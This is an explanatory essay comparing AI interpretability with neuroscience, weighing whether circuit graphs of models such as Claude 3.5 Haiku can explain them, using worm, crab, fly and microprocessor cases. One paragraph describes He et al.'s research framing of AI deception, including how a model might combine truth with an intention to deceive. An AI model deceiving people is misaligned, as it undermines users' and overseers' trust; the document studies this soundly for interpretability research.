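| The worm's wiring diagram | Neurons, chemical synapses, many gap junctions | Signs, strengths, diffusing signals | Intervention and short account, for the touch reflex | The map, lesions, mutants and a related worm |
| Signals in the worm | The wiring, plus responses to stimulating single neurons | Responses to combined inputs and in moving worms | Intervention, for stimulating neurons in new worms | Recordings, which gave good predictions but no short account |
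| The crab's stomach circuit | Every synapse, with its sign and transmitter | Each animal's ion channel settings | Intervention (often), short account, repair (nearly); new conditions only at moderate temperatures | Decades of recordings, selective killing and models |
| The microprocessor | Every transistor and its state at every moment | An idea of what to look for | None, using neuroscience methods | Engineers' knowledge of logic gates and binary numbers |
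| Fly circuits | Wiring, synapse counts, likely transmitters | Properties of neurons, peptides, internal states | Intervention (compass, feeding), new conditions (motion), short account (compass, motion) | Theories, known tasks and experiments on flies |
| Simulated animals | A connectome and a simulated body | Most properties of the neurons | None for the fly with a worm's connectome; a few interventions for Minnick's fly | Comparisons with shuffled wiring and known pathways |
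| Small AI models | All weights and activations | The algorithm | Intervention and short account (addition), new conditions (brackets) | Familiar mathematics and ablations |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | All weights and activations, and a graph for each prompt | Much of the attention, and whatever the error terms absorbed | Intervention and short account, for selected prompts | Labelled features and interventions |

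### The sceptical argument in steps

Written out, the argument from the worm and the chip runs as follows:

1. The worm's wiring diagram was not enough to explain its behaviour.
2. The chip's wiring diagram was not enough for neuroscience methods to work out how it computes.
3. A circuit graph of an AI model is similar to these diagrams in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore even a complete circuit graph will not be enough to understand an AI model.

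The claim about the worm is true, but the worm's map lacked much of what determines its behavior. Once Creamer and colleagues fitted the connection strengths to recordings, the same wiring predicted the worm's responses well. Biologists knew more about the crab's connections, including their signs, but still couldn't reproduce its rhythm until they measured how each neuron behaves by itself. For every nervous system in the table, researchers lacked some physical fact, whereas an AI model's weights and program contain everything needed to run it. The animal cases and the two-input unit therefore show that connections are not enough without strengths and response rules, and nobody expects AI models to be an exception.

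The chip is a better precedent for AI models than the worm because Jonas and Kording had all the physical facts about it. But their result applies only to the seven methods they used, each of them once, and an engineer could find adders in the same netlist. Worm researchers needed more data, but more data would not have helped Jonas and Kording, who needed a better idea of what to do with the data they had.

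The weakest step in the argument is the claim that AI circuit graphs are similar to wiring diagrams of brains and chips. A netlist records a chip's physical parts, but researchers choose the features in a circuit graph because people can name them, so a good graph is closer to an engineer's diagram of logic gates. The model may also not compute with those features, in which case the graph is wrong in a way that a netlist can't be.

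In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah instead likens a model's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs the program. If this comparison is right, the 6502's netlist corresponds to the architecture, which AI researchers designed and already understand. The weights correspond to the code in the Donkey Kong cartridge, which Jonas and Kording did not try to read. Their failure is then weaker evidence about whether weights can be read than it first seems, although compiled code is also hard to read.

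The argument depends less on biological differences than on whether people can use a diagram of a system to explain what it does. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah says that separately trained vision models learn some of the same features, and that a few of these resemble what neuroscientists have found in people. But a chip is nothing like a brain either, and it was still a useful test of neuroscience methods.

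In every case in the table where researchers understood something, they had used more than a diagram. This is good support for a weaker form of the conclusion, that a circuit graph *by itself* won't bring understanding. But eight cases are a small sample, and the worm and chip are famous partly because people found them disappointing. How much more AI researchers would need, and whether they can get it, depends on how their situation differs from that of biologists.

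### Advantages over neuroscience

Olah, who was "struck by how much easier my job is than a neuroscientist's", listed some of these differences in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021). Four of them are directly relevant to the worm and chip cases.

| Advantage | Obstacle for worm researchers that it removes | What happened with the chip anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can record every unit on any number of inputs | Noisy recordings, missing neurons, worms held still under a microscope | Recordings of every transistor made some look tuned to brightness |
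| They know every weight | Unknown signs and strengths | The netlist was enough to run the chip but did not label its parts |
| They can change any unit at will | Slow experiments on a few neurons per animal | Forcing transistors on produced false specialists in Donkey Kong |
| Everyone can study the same model | Differences between individual worms | Every copy of the simulated chip was identical |

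Jonas and Kording had all four advantages, so an AI researcher who has avoided the worm researchers' problems is where Jonas and Kording started. But these advantages also make it easy to follow up each result, which Jonas and Kording did not do. Someone who suspects that a feature stands for Texas can test it on a thousand prompts in a morning. Crab researchers needed about 30 years of such follow-up work, and each experiment required a new animal.

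Olah listed two further advantages that the chip study did not exploit. One is that many networks reuse the same weights. In an image model, copies of one unit detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture, which can reduce the number of distinct units in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Olah put the number of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, at about 150 million, and the number of distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image model, at about 1,000. Lappalainen's team used the same kind of repetition in the fly's eye to make its model manageable. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in the text, but they still have billions of distinct weights.

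The other advantage is that researchers can design an input for a particular unit. They start with random noise and adjust it step by step to make the unit respond more strongly. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit probably detects whole heads, and if only an ear appears, it may respond to ears. Similarly, an engineer might look for a chip's adder by running a program that only adds. The pictures need checking too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that such methods can produce compelling images that are only weakly connected to what the model computes.

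Because researchers can intervene freely on AI models, they can also attempt the repair test, the hardest of the four. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large piece of an image model from scratch and spliced it into the original. That comes close to passing Jonas and Kording's version of the test.

Researchers have benefited less from sharing a model when studying commercial language models. Olah could recognise InceptionV1's units by sight because many people had studied that one network for years. Only Anthropic can trace circuits in Claude, so outsiders who want to check Anthropic's findings have to look for similar circuits in open models such as Llama. Companies also replace their models every few months, and it is unclear how much of what people learn about one will hold for the next.

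### Size, missing plans and uncertain units

AI models are also much bigger than the systems that biologists and engineers have explained. The 6502 netlist has 3,510 transistors and the worm has 302 neurons, while Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Suppose a computer could test the effect of one feature on another in a thousandth of a second. A typical 20-token prompt would activate about 4,700 features, which form 11 million pairs. Testing those pairs would take about three hours, and testing all 450 trillion pairs in the transcoder would take about 14,000 years. Running many computers at once would help, and programs can now label graphs for a few cents each, but someone still has to check the labels.

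The design of chips also makes them easier to explain. Slides from a talk by Kording, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor*, give the standard explanation in layers, from the instruction decoder down to the silicon. Engineers keep these layers separate so that they can work on one without thinking about the others. Training an AI model rewards only good answers, not this kind of separation.

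A system that nobody designed can still use a compact method. The fly's compass evolved without a plan, yet its circuit closely matches one that theorists had imagined. The addition network came to represent numbers as points on circles, though nobody programmed it to. But researchers can't count on finding familiar components in such a system, as an engineer can in a chip.

Researchers also can't assume they have the right parts. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. They report that separately trained sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders, often find different individual features. Taken together, though, the features cover the same *subspace*, or range of possible activity patterns.

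Two different sets of features can reproduce the same activity. Suppose a model's activity at some moment is the point (3, 1) on a plane. One set of features might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 3 and 1. Another might use directions turned by 45°, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with activations of about 2.83 and 1.41. Both sets can reproduce this point and any other on the plane, but no feature in one matches a feature in the other. A graph drawn with the first set would therefore have different nodes and connections from one drawn with the second.

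In biology, too, the neuron may not be the right unit for explaining what the cortex computes. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, respond selectively to one aspect of a task. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers left these neurons out of the analysis and could still read the same information from the others.

### Parts that make up for one another

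Ablation is the main way to check a circuit graph, but it can mislead when the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues compare AI models with a case from zebra finches. When experimenters briefly silence one region of a finch's brain, its song breaks down at once, which suggests that the song depends on the region. But when they destroy the region, the song recovers after a while. Silencing the region had disturbed other circuits that receive signals from it, which made the region seem more important to the song than it was.

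In language models the error often goes the other way, and ablation understates a part's importance. After researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the model can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. This compensation happens within the same forward pass, whereas the finch needed time to recover.

Suppose a model's score for the right answer comes from two parts, A and B. A contributes 8. B measures how far A falls short of 10 and makes up half the difference, so it contributes 1.

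| | A | B | Total | Drop from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 1 | 9 | |
| A ablated | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| A ablated, B held at its normal value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

An experimenter who only ablates A would conclude that A contributes 4, half the true figure. Holding B fixed gives the correct answer. This would be very difficult in a finch. AI researchers can do it easily, as Anthropic's team did when it held attention patterns fixed, but they have to know which parts to hold.

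Comparing several interventions can also reveal how the parts depend on one another. In mice, both halves of a brain area for planning movements become active before the mouse moves. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption, so this test alone would have made that half look unimportant. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not return to that pattern before the mouse had to respond. The experimenters inferred that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

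Compensation is therefore a reason to distrust single ablations, but a much weaker reason to think that AI models can't be understood. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. Labeling a group of features "Texas" implies such a prediction, and Anthropic's team tested it by replacing those features with ones for California.

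### Prediction, explanation and circuits

The cognitive neuroscientist Samuel Gershman is more pessimistic. In The Transmitter's *Trading places*, he observes that neuroscientists have begun to judge their models by how well they predict, while machine learning researchers have begun to look for circuits. He thinks neither trend alone will bring either group closer to understanding.

Gershman illustrates his objection to prediction with L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. It relieves the symptoms but can also cause headaches, so a program might use patients' headaches to predict how well the drug is working. If a patient takes a painkiller, the headache goes away but the drug still works, and the program's prediction fails. An explanation in terms of dopamine, the brain chemical that L-DOPA increases, would still be right. Gershman thinks that to explain a system, researchers need predictions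 that hold up under interventions, but they also have to measure and change its components.

The objection to circuits is that experimenters may find them where they don't exist. Gershman cites evidence from machine learning that interventions can lead researchers to wrongly attribute a function to one part of a network, and that researchers can change a specific behaviour by editing weights outside the part they had identified. Suppose the score for an answer is the sum of two signals, P and Q. Adding 2 to either signal raises the score by 2, so a successful edit to Q does not show that the model stores the answer in Q. Simplified descriptions of a network's activity may also fit its training data but fail on new data.

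These results count strongly against claims that rest on one successful intervention, but less against the Dallas circuit, because researchers had labelled its features beforehand and correctly predicted several different outcomes. Gershman still hopes that exchanges between the two fields will lead to new approaches.

Other neuroscientists would rather reconsider what kind of understanding they are looking for. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), Bence Ölveczky of Harvard writes that tracing signals from one group of neurons to the next explained how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. This approach hasn't worked for the cortex, and Ölveczky suggests that neuroscientists may need a new concept of understanding. Neuroscientists don't agree on one, and according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*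 (2026), they are divided about whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand brains.

For AI models, prediction alone would be far too easy a standard, since an exact copy of the model would meet it.

### Starting from the task

Two groups suggested in 2024 that interpretability researchers should borrow Marr's levels of analysis. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues complain that in many studies, researchers find a component that affects a behaviour but don't explain what the component does. In one example they give, researchers located the layers where a language model seemed to store a fact, but editing those layers did not reliably change the fact.

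They recommend that researchers first define the task, then propose steps that could carry it out, then look for operations in the network that could perform the steps. Their own example is recalling a fact such as the capital of France. A model could do this by raising the scores of everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, then adding the scores. With some invented numbers:

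| | Paris | Lyon | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with France | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Associated with capitals | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Paris gets the highest score. If the proposal is right, removing the "capital" scores would leave Paris and Lyon tied, which an experimenter can check. The last step of Haiku's Dallas circuit works much like this, and Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test by suppressing the "say a capital" features.

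Vilas and colleagues cite the verdict that large projects to map brains from the bottom up "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason they give is that a single neural circuit rarely matches a single step of an algorithm. Another is that mappers also make assumptions, such as which parts to record, and are less likely to test assumptions they haven't stated. Vilas and colleagues still want researchers to study the parts as well as develop theory, and to let findings at one level limit what they consider at the others.

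He et al. apply the same scheme to deception. At the level of the task, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system, and why a model lies on some occasions and tells the truth on others. At the level of the algorithm, they would ask how the model represents the truth and combines it with an intention to deceive. At the physical level, they would ask whether these representations are in particular parts of the model or spread throughout it. In 2024 most interpretability research concerned the physical level, and He et al. thought the level of the task was the most neglected.

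The compass and addition circuits support this advice, because they made sense once someone had a suitable method in mind. But it is hard to follow for abilities that nobody can define. Deception, unlike addition, has no exact definition, so a team could spend years arguing about the top level before examining any weights. Yet Anthropic's team traced the Dallas circuit without a formal definition of factual recall.

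### Short explanations of very large models

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against the whole project. They point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long, or about a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

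Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite experience with AI models. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and the components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study pressure and temperature without tracing molecules.

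Understanding a large model may not require squeezing a terabyte into a kilobyte, a billionfold reduction that nobody has come close to achieving. The addition network's weights would fill about a megabyte, and a paragraph with five frequencies describes most of what it does, which is a reduction of about a thousandfold. If a large model had a million abilities, and someone could describe each in a paragraph, the full account would fill about a gigabyte, which is a thousandth of a terabyte. No one could read it all, but a person with one question could look up the relevant paragraph.

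Scientists routinely answer questions this way. A neuroscientist writing in Nautilus reduced a huge set of recordings to fewer than two dozen pages, which left out whatever didn't bear on the questions asked, "like a map leaves out irrelevant details of a territory". The Dallas circuit likewise answers one question about Haiku and leaves out almost everything else in the model.

This reply works for questions about a particular answer or ability, but not for questions such as whether any prompt at all will make a model help with an attack, because the answer may depend on a detail that every short summary leaves out. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the danger often lies in unusual cases, but the broad patterns of activity they prefer to study can miss exceptions too.

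Some of Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence is out of date because programs can now label graphs. But Anthropic's newer method of translating activations into sentences is closer to what they recommended than circuit tracing is. The comparison with weather is imperfect. Averages work for air because any nitrogen molecule can stand in for another, but a model's weights are not interchangeable.

### How many experiments a circuit could need

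A short explanation might exist but be impossible to find. Vilas's collaborator Federico Adolfi has studied this problem mathematically, and Vilas and colleagues cite his work when they warn that searching for fine-grained explanations may not be feasible in large models. According to one such result, which Gershman describes, the number of silencing experiments needed to fully understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case, and settling for an approximate understanding does not remove the difficulty.

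If the output of a 20-part network changes only when an experimenter silences one exact set of parts, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets to test. Each wrong guess rules out only the set tested. Each extra part doubles the number of sets, so 235 parts, about as many as the features active on one token in Haiku, would give more than 10⁷⁰.

Other arrangements are much easier to work out. Suppose ten of the 20 parts are copies of one another, and any one of them is enough for the behaviour. Silencing the parts one at a time would not change the behaviour. But an experimenter could identify the ten copies in 21 experiments by silencing all 20 parts and then restoring each by itself to see whether the behaviour returns.

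A worst-case result means that no method can be fast on every possible network, but it doesn't show that trained networks are among the hard ones. In the addition network, removing any one of the five important frequencies did obvious damage, so simple experiments were informative. Reading the weights can also make some experiments unnecessary. If the exact set of silenced parts matters because a single unit detects it, a researcher can read the set directly from the signs of that unit's 20 weights.

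Large models aren't guaranteed to be easy to interpret, either. They compute through many layers, so reading their weights may be no quicker than experimenting on them, and ARC's researchers failed to explain a network with only 432 weights. The mathematics is a good reason not to promise a method that will find every circuit in every model, but it is little help in predicting how many circuits researchers will find in a particular one.

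### Explaining how a network came about

Lillicrap and Kording suggested explaining how a network learns to avoid the search, since the learning rules are short even when a description of the trained network is not. Biologists can do something similar. In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador ask how to write a program that lets a single cell build itself into a brain. The program must fit into a genome of about a gigabyte and finish within about a year, and the same approach should work for 302 neurons or ten billion.

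A list of the human brain's connections would not fit in the genome. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) puts the brain at nearly 10¹⁴ connections among about 10¹¹ neurons. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, so listing just the target of each connection would take about 460,000 gigabytes. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections. For the worm, listing the target of each synapse and gap junction would take only about six kilobytes, so this storage argument applies only to larger brains.

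Kerstjens and Zador find that the obvious programs fail because of their size or speed, and that the remaining ones resemble what embryos do. They think this approach may recover the brain's design, and contrast it with the discouraging results of Lazebnik's radio and the microprocessor. A World Economic Forum article (2020) similarly suggests that even if nobody can say what each signal in a network means, one can understand the role of its neurons in relation to the goal of learning, such as winning a video game.

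AI developers already have this kind of knowledge. They wrote the training program, chose the goal and collected the data, and can repeat the training if they can afford it. This helps explain why a model is good at some things and poor at others, but they can't predict from it which circuit a particular model will end up with, as the differences among Lappalainen's 50 fly models show. Living things vary for similar reasons. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* attributes part of the brain's structure to chance events during development that no one could predict from the genome. To find out why a particular model gave a particular answer, researchers still have to look inside that model.

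AI researchers can read every weight in their models and still don't understand them, so biologists may wonder why anyone should spend years mapping a brain. A sensible answer is that a map contributes to understanding but isn't enough on its own. No one could have traced the Dallas circuit without the weights, and the fly's wiring let biologists test an existing theory of its compass. A map is most useful when researchers already have a theory to test or recordings to combine with it. This is a reason to develop methods of analysis alongside the maps, but Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, finds that, with one exception, neuroscientists' analysis tools have changed little in a decade of large data-gathering projects.

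### Practising on networks with known answers

Jonas and Kording wanted researchers to try their methods on systems they already understood. Vilas and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They call for what philosophers of science call a severe test, which a false explanation would very probably fail, and suggest checking whether a method can reject wrong explanations of a system whose design is known.

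To judge a method's report of a circuit, researchers need to know how often the method reports circuits that don't exist, as well as how often it finds those that do. Suppose a method reports a two-step route in 95% of networks that have one and in 60% of networks that don't. If half of all networks have such a route, a positive report is right only 61% of the time, because 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61. If the method reported a route in only 5% of the networks without one, a positive report would be right 95% of the time. Researchers can't measure either error rate on Haiku, since nobody has an independent list of its circuits.

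Researchers can measure these rates on networks they have built. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, converts a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. The program then serves as the ground truth. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method may do well on them only because nothing interferes with the circuit. InterpBench, a later collection of transformers trained to follow chosen circuits, is meant to be a more realistic test because their weights look more like those of ordinary models.

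Even these networks do one small task each. The 6502 is still unusual as a test because it does many things and people know how it does them. An equivalent for language models would have to combine hundreds of known circuits that share the same units, since shared units make real models hard to read. If a method could separate those circuits without reporting any that weren't there, its graph of Haiku would deserve more trust.
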